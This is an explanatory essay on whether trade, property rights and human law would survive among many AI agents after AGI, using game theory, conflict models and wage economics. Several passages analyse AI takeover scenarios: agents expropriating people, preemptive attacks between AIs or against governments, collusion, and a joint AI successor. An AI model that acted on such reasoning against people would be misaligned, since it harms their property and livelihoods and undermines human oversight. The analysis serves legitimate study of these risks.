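# Conditions for trade, property rights and human institutions to last among many AI agents after AGI

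## What it would mean for trade and human law to continue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists who study its consequences picture a large population of AI agents. These are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and that buy, sell and make agreements as they do so. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent told only to make a million dollars on a retail website. If agents like that did most of the world's work, people would depend on them for income, goods and perhaps policing. What would keep the agents trading with each other and with people when they could take what they wanted instead? And what would keep them under laws that people make?

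Opinions differ widely on whether AIs would keep trading with people and respecting their property. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs with the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm would find small, repeated trades with people more rewarding than violence. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, points out that every complex economy that works depends on secure property rights. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an essay on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that AIs might keep property rights among themselves but predicts that they would leave people out. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who convened a workshop on the subject in July 2025, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests still count after AGI (*David Duvenaud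 reflects on post-AGI workshop*). This is one organiser's view of a young field, and it doesn't rule out such a path.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Some of the disagreement arises because "trade and law continue" can mean three different things. The first is that AI agents trade with each other instead of robbing each other. The second is that humans keep their property and do not suffer expropriation, which is the taking of property by force, or by law without payment. The third is that human institutions still govern, so AI agents comply with the decisions of courts and parliaments.

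Peace among AIs, secure human property and human government can each exist without the other two. Suppose a retired teacher owns a house and some shares in a port that AI agents run. The agents might honour every contract among themselves, yet clear her street for a warehouse, cancel her shares and ignore the court that rules in her favour. Or they might raid each other's data centres, with no parliament able to stop them, while her house and dividends stay safe because the agents' makers built them all to leave human property alone. Or parliament might still be firmly in charge, but seize the port without compensation to pay for a campaign against agents that keep sabotaging each other. An ordinary government could do this, since any government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it.

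The essay *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that AIs could have peace among themselves without security for people. Two AIs that agree on what belongs to each need not also agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans, if the humans could not put up much of a fight. The essay argues that robbing people would not give an AI a reputation among other AIs as a thief, just as nobody thinks a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn. But people, unlike hens, would start out as owners under the same property rules that the AIs use. How much that difference protects people is one of the main points in dispute.

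The same essay describes a case where law survives in name only. The founders of a city decree that mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. We can expect the human residents to soon hold nearly all the power, even if we don't know the date of the revolution or the form of the next government. Applying this example to AI assumes a gap in ability as wide as the one between people and mice. That assumption fits superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person or human organisation) better than AI that has only just reached the human level.

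People could also end up with nothing even if nobody robs them. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers cannot always tell them from ordinary ones. In every stable equilibrium of the model, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This happens because prices fail to steer resources, so secure property rights would not by themselves guarantee that people have anything to live on.

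### What a property right is in practice

A property right is a claim, respected by others or enforced by an authority, to use, keep and sell something. Lawyers and economists divide this claim into narrower rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Property and Ownership* (2004) lists a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others in, and a power to transfer the title. The economist Armen Alchian, writing for Econlib, puts more weight on income. In his account, an owner decides how to use a resource, receives what it yields, and may sell or rent out any part of those rights. These distinctions matter because an owner can lose one right and keep the others. The teacher, for example, could keep her share certificates and her right to sell them while the agents running the port made sure she never received a dividend.

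A person can therefore hold legal title to a thing without controlling it, or control it without title. The textbook chapter *Economic Property Rights* distinguishes a legal right, which is a person's authority under the law to make a choice about a thing, from an economic right, which is the person's expected ability to make that choice in fact. The strength of an economic right is the probability that the choice will go through. Lacking a deed weakens a squatter's hold on land only because the squatter can expect little help from police and courts. Someone walking in Central Park late at night has every legal right to be there but may still be robbed. On this view, legal title usually strengthens an economic right but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

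The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects that control without legal sanction is only possession, and that the word "property" should imply rights that the law recognises. This dispute is partly about words, but it matters for the teacher's case. If AI agents leave her house alone out of indifference, she has a strong economic right to it in the textbook's sense, but in Hodgson's terms she only possesses it unless a legal order still recognises her as the owner.

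### What holds a property right up

The most familiar support for property rights is enforcement by an authority. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Jennifer decides to close a steel factory she owns, and her employees occupy the building to keep it running. She calls the police, who enforce her decision by evicting them at public expense.

In *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010), the economist David Friedman asks why the police enforce property rights. If my property is mine because the police will arrest whoever takes it, something must enforce my right to have the police act, and something else must enforce that. Adding another layer of officials never ends the series. This would be a practical problem in a society where AI agents did the work of the police and the courts, because the enforcers would themselves be among the parties that the law is supposed to restrain.

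Friedman's own answer begins with territorial animals. A bird or fish commits itself to fight harder the further an intruder comes in, and since a fight to the death usually does even the winner more harm than the territory is worth, the intruder retreats without any law to make it. Medieval Iceland had courts but no executive to carry out their judgments, so a successful plaintiff enforced the verdict with the help of kin and allies, and a killer either paid the victim's family or risked their revenge. Friedman thinks modern societies work in much the same way. Each person has a view of what is his and will accept unreasonably large losses to defend it, and there is order as long as those views rarely conflict.

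He says the intruder has reason to retreat unless one fighter is much more formidable than the other. The mechanism could therefore work well between AI agents of similar strength, but it might do very little to protect a householder from a superintelligence, and the householder would need some other support.

### When honesty pays

The value of future dealings could provide that other support. Suppose two agents exchange goods once a month, and each gains 10 if both deliver. An agent that takes the other's goods and sends nothing in return gains 30, but the victim never deals with it again, so the cheater gains nothing afterwards. If there were only one exchange, an agent would gain more by cheating. When the same parties face the same choice again and again, which economists call a *repeated game*, delivering can become the better option.

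Whether it does depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a party values a gain next period against the same gain now. Call it δ. An agent with δ = 0.9 counts 10 next month as worth 9 today, 10 the month after as worth 8.1, and so on. The two courses of action are then worth:

- honest trade for ever: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
- cheating now: 30

Honest trade is worth at least as much to an agent as theft if 10/(1 − δ) is at least 30, so δ must be at least 2/3. An agent with δ = 0.5 values honest trade at 20 and therefore cheats, while one with δ = 0.9 values it at 100 and delivers. Delaying the theft doesn't change this, because the agent faces the same comparison every month.

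The online chapter *Repeated Games* gives the general rule that the critical discount factor is the temptation minus the reward, divided by the temptation minus the punishment, which here is (30 − 10)/(30 − 0), or 2/3. The result can be fragile. If the prize for cheating rises from 30 to 300, the threshold rises to about 0.97. If the prize stays at 30 but the cheat can earn 8 a month elsewhere after the break, the threshold is about 0.91. If the cheat can earn 10 a month without its victim, perhaps because it has taken the victim's factory and runs it equally well, it loses nothing when the trade ends, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

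Rasmusen names two sources of the discounting that δ measures, which are a preference for having things sooner and the chance that the game ends after the present period. A perfectly patient AI agent that faced a one-in-three chance each month of shutdown or replacement would therefore have a discount factor of 2/3, which is exactly the threshold. A last round that everyone can foresee is worse, because both sides will cheat in it. Neither then has a reason to be honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The example also assumes that the two sides' strength stays constant. An agent that expects to be far stronger next year may be unable to make a believable promise about what it will do then, which economists call a commitment problem.

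Even where repeated dealings keep trade honest, they do not determine who benefits. Game theorists have proved, in what are called the folk theorems, roughly that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible arrangement that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Honest trade between AIs and people is one such arrangement, but so is honest trade among AIs that leaves people with barely more than they could secure by their own strength.

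Which rules last then depends on shared expectations. A *focal point* is a rule that parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, and Friedman describes civil order as an elaborate example: a set of imaginary lines that mark what each of us believes he is entitled to and will accept heavy losses to defend. He also uses it to explain why the police enforce the law without an endless chain of enforcers above them. Officers do so because they expect other officers, judges and citizens to do the same. Human law has an advantage as a focal point for AI agents because it already exists and covers nearly everything. But expectations can also settle on a line that has AIs on one side and people on the other.

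### One agent, many copies or many agents

This assumes more than one party. Independent AI agents are AI systems that pursue separate goals and do not act as one party, even if they are similar in design. It is disputed whether there will be many of them or a single AI that dominates the rest. If a single AI dominated, the monthly sum above would include no other AI. Peace among AIs would be trivial, and the safety of human property would depend on the dominant AI's goals and on whatever control people kept over it.

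Many copies of one model are harder to classify. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* counts any number of copies as a single AI if they all work toward the same end, so a million agents could amount to one party. Copies that serve different owners may compete, but Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents would make correlated mistakes, which do not average out across an economy. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes.

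Copying also weakens the threat that keeps a trader honest. In the worked example, that threat is the victim's refusal to deal with the cheat again. If the cheat's owner can delete it and send a fresh copy under a new name, the victim may not know whom to refuse. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) points out that economic institutions rest on assumptions about the people in them, and that for artificial agents one can assign identity, memory, ownership and the right to payment separately.

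A world of many distinct agents suits the theory best, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may begin that way, as a patchwork of specialised agents whose general ability comes from working together. In a large market, though, agents would often meet strangers, so the threat of losing one partner would not be enough to deter fraud. Records of past behaviour can help by letting later partners punish it. For people and firms, such records attach to legal names and registrations, but Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents had no equivalent as of September 2025. The records would also have to be hard to forge. In a model by Pei (2025) that they cite, players can manipulate their own records. Cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, though it sometimes survives if their lives are of medium length.

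AI agents might not need records if they could read each other's code. Tennenholtz (2004) showed that such programs can cooperate even in a single exchange, for example if each follows the rule "deliver only if the other program is the same as mine". Today's AI systems are far harder to read than such a program, and Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what these systems are optimising. If later systems could read each other, that would help peace among AIs but do little for people, who could not inspect an AI's mind or offer their own for inspection.

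Agents that start out independent may not stay independent. In experiments, separate pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which an economy of many specialised firms abruptly becomes one of a few very large firms once AI makes it cheap enough to run different kinds of business together. AIs might even build a joint successor to pursue their combined goals, as *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* suggests, and people would then face one party instead of many.

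## When agents without a government fight and when they trade: Hirshleifer's model

A trader can refuse to deal again with a partner who cheated it, but refusing doesn't stop a stronger party from coming back to take the rest by force. Agents with no police or courts above them therefore have to put some of their resources into defence, and much of what they use to defend themselves can also be used to attack. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out when such rivals settle into a stable division of resources and when that division collapses.

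Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, and states competing for the world's resources. Each of these has some order. Gang territories and national borders, for example, can stay in place for years. He contrasts anarchy with "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to resources and everyone consumes them on the move, as fish do in the open sea. Anarchy can dissolve into amorphy or give way to a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

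### Dividing effort between production and fighting

Each rival in the model controls part of a fixed stock of resources, which we can call land. It puts some of what it controls into production, which gives it income, and the rest into fighting. In the set-up that Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, takes over from Hirshleifer, the same fighting effort serves both to take from others and to repel them. If rival *i* spends F_i on fighting and there are N rivals, its share of the land is:

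- F_i^m / (F_1^m + F_2^m + … + F_N^m)

The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of fighting, or how much a lead in effort counts. If A spends twice as much on fighting as B, A gets 59% of the land when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1, and 89% when m is 3. High walls and difficult terrain keep m low, while weapons that turn a small lead into a large victory make it high.

In this formula, the division of land depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. If both sides double their spending, the land stays divided as before and both have less left for production. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, a 2025 paper on pairwise contests, uses the same formula for the probability of winning a fight in which the winner takes both sides' resources.

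### Why a division holds or collapses

Hirshleifer's first condition for a lasting division is that m must be below 1, because land won in one round provides resources for fighting in the next. Suppose A and B always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, but A starts with four times as much land. If m is 0.5, A has twice as much land as B after one round, then 1.4 times and 1.2 times as much, approaching equality. If m is 2, even a small lead grows. If A starts with 10% more land than B, it has 46% more after two rounds and 21 times as much after five. A division can therefore survive bad luck when m is 0.5, but one rival ends up with nearly everything when m is 2.

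The second condition is that each rival's income exceeds the minimum it needs to survive. This can fail even when m is low, if the land is poor, the rivals are many, or fighting uses up too much of what they could produce. Some rivals then starve or give up, and the old division ends.

How much fighting goes on while both conditions hold? The simplest case has N equal rivals and linear production, so that twice the productive effort yields twice the income. Let f be the fraction of its resources that a rival spends on fighting. The answer comes in three steps:

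- When holdings have stopped changing from round to round, a rival's land is proportional to f^(m/(1 − m)). Its income is its land multiplied by (1 − f).
- Each rival raises f until the land it would gain is worth no more than the output it would give up. For equal rivals, this happens where f/(1 − f) = (m/(1 − m)) × (N − 1)/N.
- Solving for f gives f = m(N − 1)/(N − m).

| Number of rivals | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 | m = 0.95 |
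|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| 10 | 18% | 47% | 78% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

Having more agents does not bring peace by itself. When m is 0.5, two rivals each spend a third of their resources on fighting, and ten each spend 47%. Each of the ten has more reason to fight because it can still win nine-tenths of the land, while each of two rivals can win only half. This effect is limited, since the fraction of resources spent on fighting never rises above m. As m approaches 1, nearly everything goes to fighting, however many rivals there are.

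Adding rivals does more damage through the second condition, that each must earn enough to survive. If the land could yield 100 without any fighting, each of N rivals earns 100(1 − m)/(N − m). With m at 0.5, ten rivals earn about 5.3 each. If each needs 5 to survive, the land can support at most ten. If m rises to 0.8, it can support only four.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

These figures assume that rivals fight over land. In Hausken's version, they fight over a common pool of what everyone has produced. With m at 0.5, his equations again have two rivals spending a third of their resources on fighting, but ten rivals spend 82%, and the share approaches 100% as the number of rivals grows. But m reaching 1 has no special effect, because nobody carries captured land into the next round. A large group of AI agents would therefore waste more on fighting if they stole each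 other's output, whereas if they stole the chips and power stations that produce it, the winner of one fight could use them in the next.

The formula also rules out complete disarmament. If no rival put any resources into fighting, the first to put in a trivial amount would take everything. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses a different formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' forces rather than their ratio. Peace is then a possible equilibrium, along with submission, insurgency and war. So the model's prediction that every rival always fights a little comes partly from the choice of formula. The same analysis finds that better weapons are an important cause of conflict and less often end it.

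Hirshleifer also treats each rival as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, replaces these actors with groups whose members would each prefer that someone else did the fighting. Contrary to Hirshleifer, he finds that production and fighting can continue side by side even with m above 1, because free-riding holds down each group's war effort. Human armies have free-riders, but a thousand copies of an AI that all want the same thing might not. They would then be closer to Hirshleifer's single actor, without the free-riding that may have made human anarchy more stable.

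### When one side is much stronger

Friedman's territorial animals keep the peace best when they are similar in strength. But in the model in Wittenberg (2022), *Predatory equilibria*, where people can produce or take what others produce, many of the worst outcomes, including economic collapse in some cases, appear when the players are fairly evenly matched and predation brings large gains. The two results are compatible, because evenly matched rivals may avoid a fight to the death and still put much of their effort into raiding and guarding.

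Inequality can reduce this waste without helping the weaker side. Suppose an AI and a human community divide land that could yield 100, m is 0.5, and each unit of the AI's fighting effort counts for as much as a hundred of the community's. In the model's solution, the AI puts about 6% of its resources into fighting and the community puts in 48%. The community keeps only 7% of the land and earns about 3.6. If it needs 5 to survive, it dies out, even though this world might look more peaceful because fighting uses up about 9% of all resources, compared with a third when the two sides were equal.

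### Why rational parties fight instead of making a deal

Hirshleifer's rivals choose how much to fight, but they do not bargain. Since fighting uses up resources, both should be able to gain by agreeing on a division instead. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) is the standard account of why rivals sometimes fail to agree.

Suppose A and B both claim a group of data centres worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can therefore expect 50 from a fight and B can expect 30. Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, is better for both than fighting. This range is 20 wide because that is the total cost the two sides avoid by not fighting.

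Fearon's first explanation for why bargaining fails is private information. If B believes that A's chance of winning is only 30%, B expects 60 from a fight and will let A have no more than 40, which A refuses. A could tell B that it is stronger than that, but a weak A would make the same claim to get a better deal. Proving strength can also reduce it. An AI agent whose strength lies in a flaw in its rival's software that the rival has not found cannot demonstrate the flaw without giving the rival a chance to repair it.

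The second explanation is the commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over something the parties can't divide, such as sole control of a network, are also commitment problems. The parties could let one side have the network and pay the other, or draw lots for it, if each could trust the other to honour the arrangement.

Rational parties may also fight because peace uses up resources, which *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists as a separate reason for war. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, derive conditions under which rivals fight in equilibrium because a settlement under threat uses up resources. In Hirshleifer's model, two equal rivals with m at 0.5 could produce 50 each, but they earn 33 because they never stop arming. If one all-out war would leave a single winner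 with no one to arm against, each has an even chance of earning 100 a year, or 50 on average. If the war destroyed a year's income for each side, the higher average income would make up the loss in two years. Mutual disarmament would give both sides 50 for certain, but neither can be sure that the other will stay disarmed.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Commitment is hardest when the balance of power is changing quickly. Suppose the disputed data centres will yield 10 this year and 90 over the rest of their life. If A and B fight today, each has an even chance of winning and would spend 10 on the fight, so B can expect 40 from attacking. By next year, A will have improved so much that it would win nine times out of ten.

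To keep the peace, A can give B all of this year's 10. From next year, though, A could get 71 by fighting, so it will never leave B more than 19 of the remaining 90. B can therefore get at most 29 from peace, so it attacks. A would gladly promise B 45 to avoid the war, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. This can happen even if B neither hates A nor misjudges its strength.

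A slower shift in power makes a deal possible. If A's chance of winning rose only to 60%, A could get 44 by fighting next year, which leaves up to 46 for B. With this year's 10, B can get more than the 40 it expects from attacking now. The danger of a fight depends on how far power shifts before the two sides can renegotiate, relative to the losses from fighting.

Rapid AI progress would make large shifts in relative strength common. A country needs years to build a bigger navy, and its rivals can watch the shipyards. An AI agent's strength depends on its software, its chips and the number of copies it can run. Its owner can replace the software on every machine within days, and rivals get no warning of a better design discovered in private. If AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, an early lead could also widen. An agent that expects a competitor's next version to outclass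 it would be in B's position.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence. It concludes that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk that a state will attack before a rival succeeds. This logic doesn't require the parties to be governments, so it could also apply between two AI agents, or between an AI and a government that expects to lose control of it. AIs might avoid the problem if they could verify each other's promises and sign treaties that bind their successors, a possibility Assadi discusses.

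### Copying

Copying raises the number of rivals only if the copies have separate goals. Copying then also lowers the income a rival needs to survive, since a copy needs chips and electricity but no food or housing. Suppose again that the land could yield 100, with m at 0.5. If a copy can run on 0.05, the land can support a thousand copies, each spending half its resources on fighting and earning about 0.05. Hirshleifer's two conditions both hold, so this order could last. But a person who needs 5 would get only a hundredth of that if they held no more land than each copy does. People would start with much larger holdings, so their survival would depend on whether they could defend them.

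A large population may not stay equal, either. Papazyan (2026) models competing lineages that accumulate power, an asset that raises their chance of winning later conflicts. In the model, when nothing checks competition in a large society, power and resources generally end up with a few lineages. AI agents that could turn captured wealth into more copies would closely fit the model's central assumption, though the model is not about AI.

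Copying can also select for aggression. If owners or the agents themselves copy whichever agents do better than their rivals, an agent can gain by making a rival worse off. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) studies this kind of selection in small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries. The players evolve preferences that lead them to reject some peaceful divisions that ordinary self-interested players would accept. A few dominant AI lineages would be a small group in this sense, though, unlike in biological evolution, their makers could choose what to copy.

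### Cyber attack and defence

The value of m for AI agents isn't known, and cyber conflict gives reasons to expect either a low or a high one. A defender can repair a flaw once someone has used it, disconnect its most important machines and keep spare copies elsewhere. Each extra unit of attacking effort then achieves less, so m is low. But many systems run the same software, so the first agent to find a serious flaw may be able to enter all of them at once. Agents that are copies of each other would also share flaws in their own design. A slight lead could then decide the whole conflict, which would make m high.

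*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of contest models, covers both a winner-take-all contest, in which whoever commits more resources takes the whole prize, and a smoother one, in which a side that invests x against a rival's y gets x/(x + y) of the prize. The survey recommends the smoother form for cybersecurity investment problems. This form is Hirshleifer's formula with m = 1. Returns to effort diminish when m = 1, but not strongly enough for a stable division if the winner can use what it captures in the next round.

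*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, a 2026 monograph on AI agents in finance, comes closer to a formal model of conflict between AI agents. One chapter models a race between attack and defence with two linked equations for how each side's capability grows. Whether defence contains the attack or the attack grows unchecked depends on which side of a dividing line the race starts. In Hirshleifer's model the outcome depends on the technology of fighting, whereas here it also depends on who is ahead at the start. The chapter holds each side's actions constant throughout the race and does not claim an equilibrium in which both keep adjusting their strategies. It therefore shows that an attack can grow unchecked when behaviour is fixed, but not whether agents that could foresee this would change course. Thompson's model in *Some economics of artificial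 superintelligence* (2025) instead has a single superintelligence choosing between theft and trade.

### Assets that fighting destroys

Fighting in Hirshleifer's model uses up effort but leaves the land intact. Data centres and chip factories are easier to destroy than land. In the bargaining example, the range of acceptable deals was as wide as the two sides' total losses from fighting, so both have more reason to settle if a war would destroy half of what they are fighting over. An owner could also protect itself by setting its machines to wipe themselves if seized.

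Cyber attacks weaken this protection because they can capture a data centre in working order. If each side loses 1 instead of 10 in a fight, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 20 to 2, and a small misjudgement is enough to prevent agreement. The prospect of destruction also doesn't deter an attacker that only wants to keep its rival from growing stronger, because it has no use for the rival's data centre and may need fewer resources to destroy it than to capture it.

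### Whether an enforcer could arise

All of this assumes that no one has authority over the rivals. Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas studied how such an authority might emerge among peasants who face bandit raids. *Securing the Environment and Securing States* (2013) summarises the four outcomes they found. Under anarchy, each peasant guards his own crops. Under self-governance, the peasants organise a common force. Under a "Leviathan", one ruler protects them in return for a cut of what they produce. With competing lords, several rulers each take a cut and fight each other.

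AI agents could reach any of these. A common force would serve the agents that pay for it and would have no obvious reason to protect people who contribute nothing. Several AI firms that each sold protection could become competing lords. But unlike the peasants, AI agents would start out under existing governments. A government that kept control of electricity, chip production and its own AI systems would have to stay strong enough to keep enforcing order among the agents, but it would not have to create that order.

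The agents might prefer to have an enforcer if its cut is small enough. Two equal rivals with m at 0.5 lose a third of their resources to fighting, so both gain from an enforcer that stops the fighting and takes a fifth. Ten rivals would gain from one that took up to 47%. But nothing in the model keeps the enforcer's cut modest once the others have disarmed, which is the commitment problem again. Who collects the cut also matters to people. If a government they still control collects it, the cut is tax revenue and could support those who own nothing. People would get a share from an AI enforcer only if its goals included giving them one or its makers had arranged for it.

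## Living under a law shared with machines: Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about what future AIs value and more about the law that AIs and people will share. He had just attended a workshop where most of the two dozen experts thought it very important to give AIs the right values. Hanson compared the question to choosing a new country when you have to leave your own. You would look for a place where others will pay for your skills, where the things you like are cheap, and where you need not fear for your life or belongings, and you wouldn't choose by reading surveys of people's values. He concluded that if AIs get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, we shouldn't much care what they want.

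Hanson allowed that newcomers' tastes matter in some cases. Newcomers might vote to overturn the law, or be unhappy enough to revolt. They might also crowd something we like, such as a hiking trail. He expected crowding to matter little compared with peace and productivity. But AIs and people will both want land and electricity, and competition for these could decide whether people can live on what they earn.

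Hanson's proposal covers two eras. In the first, AIs are not vastly more capable than people, and people should want them to be as capable as possible, as long as they obey the law, because more capable partners offer better trades. Most of Hanson's students had told him they would prefer weak, short-lived robots of low status. In the second era, AIs are vastly more capable and people have little left to sell. They are like a retiree choosing a country, who mainly needs its residents to respect her savings. If the AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people's property, Hanson expects those savings to buy a comfortable life in a very rich world. The plan doesn't require people to keep governing, because the law only has to be acceptable to both sides.

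In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson proposes relying on contract law. Older generations would save for their later years under retirement contracts, and would use bequests to pay younger generations to keep up particular loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts simply and consistently, later generations would hesitate to break them, because one breach could lead to others and their own society would depend on contracts too. Chalmers's ideal was to prove that AIs, and every system they went on to build, had good values. Hanson thinks that would take far stricter controls than enforcing contracts, though he accepts that contracts might not work in every scenario. His proposal depends largely on whether AIs would see robbing people who produce nothing as a threat to their own contracts.

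People could also lose a great deal without anyone breaking a contract. One reader of Hanson's post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and causes fires. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive who needed it and charge market rates to anyone who came later. The same reader suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out old wealth. So a shared law can protect people only if they also have some protection against changes to it.

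### Whether shared values would be worth more

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, replied that "shared values" can mean two things. Two people who both enjoy good food share a value, but neither gains from the other's dinner. An AI could share our values in a stronger sense by wanting us to eat well, which Grace thinks would in principle be far better than trade. Suppose an economy run by AIs produces a million units a year and people's property entitles them to a hundred. Under a perfectly enforced law, people would get the hundred plus whatever they gain by exchange. If the AIs shared our values in the stronger sense, the whole million would be used for what people want.

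She still expects law to matter more in practice, because people can check whether an AI keeps a rule much more easily than they can check what it wants. An AI much smarter than us will pursue its goals in ways we cannot foresee, so we can learn little from its behaviour about whether it shares our goals. We already have this problem with companies: it is hard to find out whether a firm gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to find out whether its decisions about breaks were the best by some agreed set of values. The engineers who build an AI may feel sure of its values, but everyone else has to trust them.

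Grace's argument applies if AI improves in steps and, for a long time, no single agent becomes more powerful than the rest of society. She agrees that if one AI became more powerful than everyone else almost at once, its values would be the thing to work on, because nobody could make it obey the law.

Hanson's plan also depends on AIs having a reason to obey the law. Engineers who could reliably build in respect for the law could presumably build in other values too, and people would then need the plan less. The plan is most useful if the engineers fail, because even a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) may obey laws that other parties enforce against it.

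### What people could sell to AIs that are better at everything

In Hanson's first era, people earn a living by trading with AIs. This can work even if the AIs are better at every job, because each side gains by making whatever it gives up least to make, a principle called comparative advantage. Suppose an AI with a robot body and a person can each make circuit boards or cook meals.

| | Boards per hour | Meals per hour | Boards given up per meal |
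|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In an hour, the AI can make 100 boards or cook 20 meals, while the person can make one board or cook two meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five boards for each meal it cooks, and the person gives up only half a board. If meals sell for two boards each, the person can cook for an hour and sell both meals for four boards, instead of making one board herself. An AI that wants 20 meals can spend an hour making 100 boards and buy the meals for 40, which leaves it 60 boards it wouldn't have if it had spent the hour cooking. Both sides gain at any price between half a board and five boards a meal.

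If someone copies the AI a thousand times, the copies want more meals than people can cook, so the price of a meal rises. It stops at five boards, because at that price an AI does just as well by cooking for itself. A person now earns ten boards an hour, which is better than four. But an AI can make 100 boards in that hour, so a person's hour is worth a tenth of an AI's, and further copies will not change this.

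### What sets the wage after AGI

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. He makes three main assumptions:

- Every kind of work has a compute cost, which is the amount of computing needed to do what a person does in a given time. AGI means that this cost is finite for every kind of work, including physical work and work such as therapy.
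- The total amount of compute keeps growing without limit, while the number of workers does not.
- Markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of compute each receive what their contribution adds to output.

Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from accessory work. The economy cannot keep growing without expanding bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His possible examples include growing food, producing energy and policing. The economy can grow without expanding accessory work, such as crafts, fine dining and perhaps judging. In the model, computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and some accessory work may stay entirely in human hands. If his examples are right, people might still staff the courts after AIs had taken over most policing.

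Restrepo points out that comparative advantage, in Ricardo's original example, only requires at least one side to specialise. The larger side can do both jobs, and its costs then set the price, as the thousand AIs did by cooking for themselves. This result seems to contradict comparative advantage because many people take the theory to mean that AIs would specialise in some jobs and leave the rest to us. But if AIs made only circuit boards and people did all the cooking, the supply of boards would grow for ever while the supply of meals stood still.

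Once compute is abundant, total output approaches a simple sum:

- output = A × (Q + C)

Q is the total compute, C is the compute needed to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker whose work AIs can also do earns A times the compute she saves. Accessory work that AIs leave to people pays less, because too many people can do it. Labour's share of income can therefore be no more than C/(Q + C).

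Suppose A is 1 and C is 100. When Q is 100, output is 200 and workers receive half of it. When Q reaches 9,900, output is 10,000 and workers receive 1%. Workers still earn 100 in total, and the owners of compute receive all the added output.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers have a peak capacity of about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replicating a person's work takes as much computing as a brain does, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion workers. He cites another estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, and all human work would then be a negligible part of the total.

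Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI. To prove it, he imagines moving 1% of workers to a zone without AGI, where they would produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to earn. No rearrangement can raise output in a competitive economy, so these workers must already be earning at least that much where they are. The proof covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose heavily. If compute is plentiful and firms automate each kind of work as soon as they learn how, wages in some occupations drop suddenly, while people in the last occupations to be automated earn a large but temporary premium. The proof also assumes that people would have land for such a zone and that AIs would leave them alone there.

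### When a wage no longer pays for a living

Restrepo says his proof breaks down if AIs use a limited resource that workers also need. Copying could then push pay below what a person needs to live. In the cooking example, a person can make two meals an hour however many AIs there are, so copying alone cannot starve her. But she needs land and energy to make those meals, and she also needs housing.

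Suppose running an AI costs $1 an hour in electricity and hardware, and its owners make copies until an hour of its work sells for about that much. If a person does a tenth as much work in an hour, she earns 10 cents an hour, or $1 for a ten-hour day. She can live on that if automated farms and builders supply her food and room for 60 cents a day. But if other AIs would pay $3 a day to use the same land and energy for data centres, her wage won't cover her food and room, even though she still has a comparative advantage in cooking.

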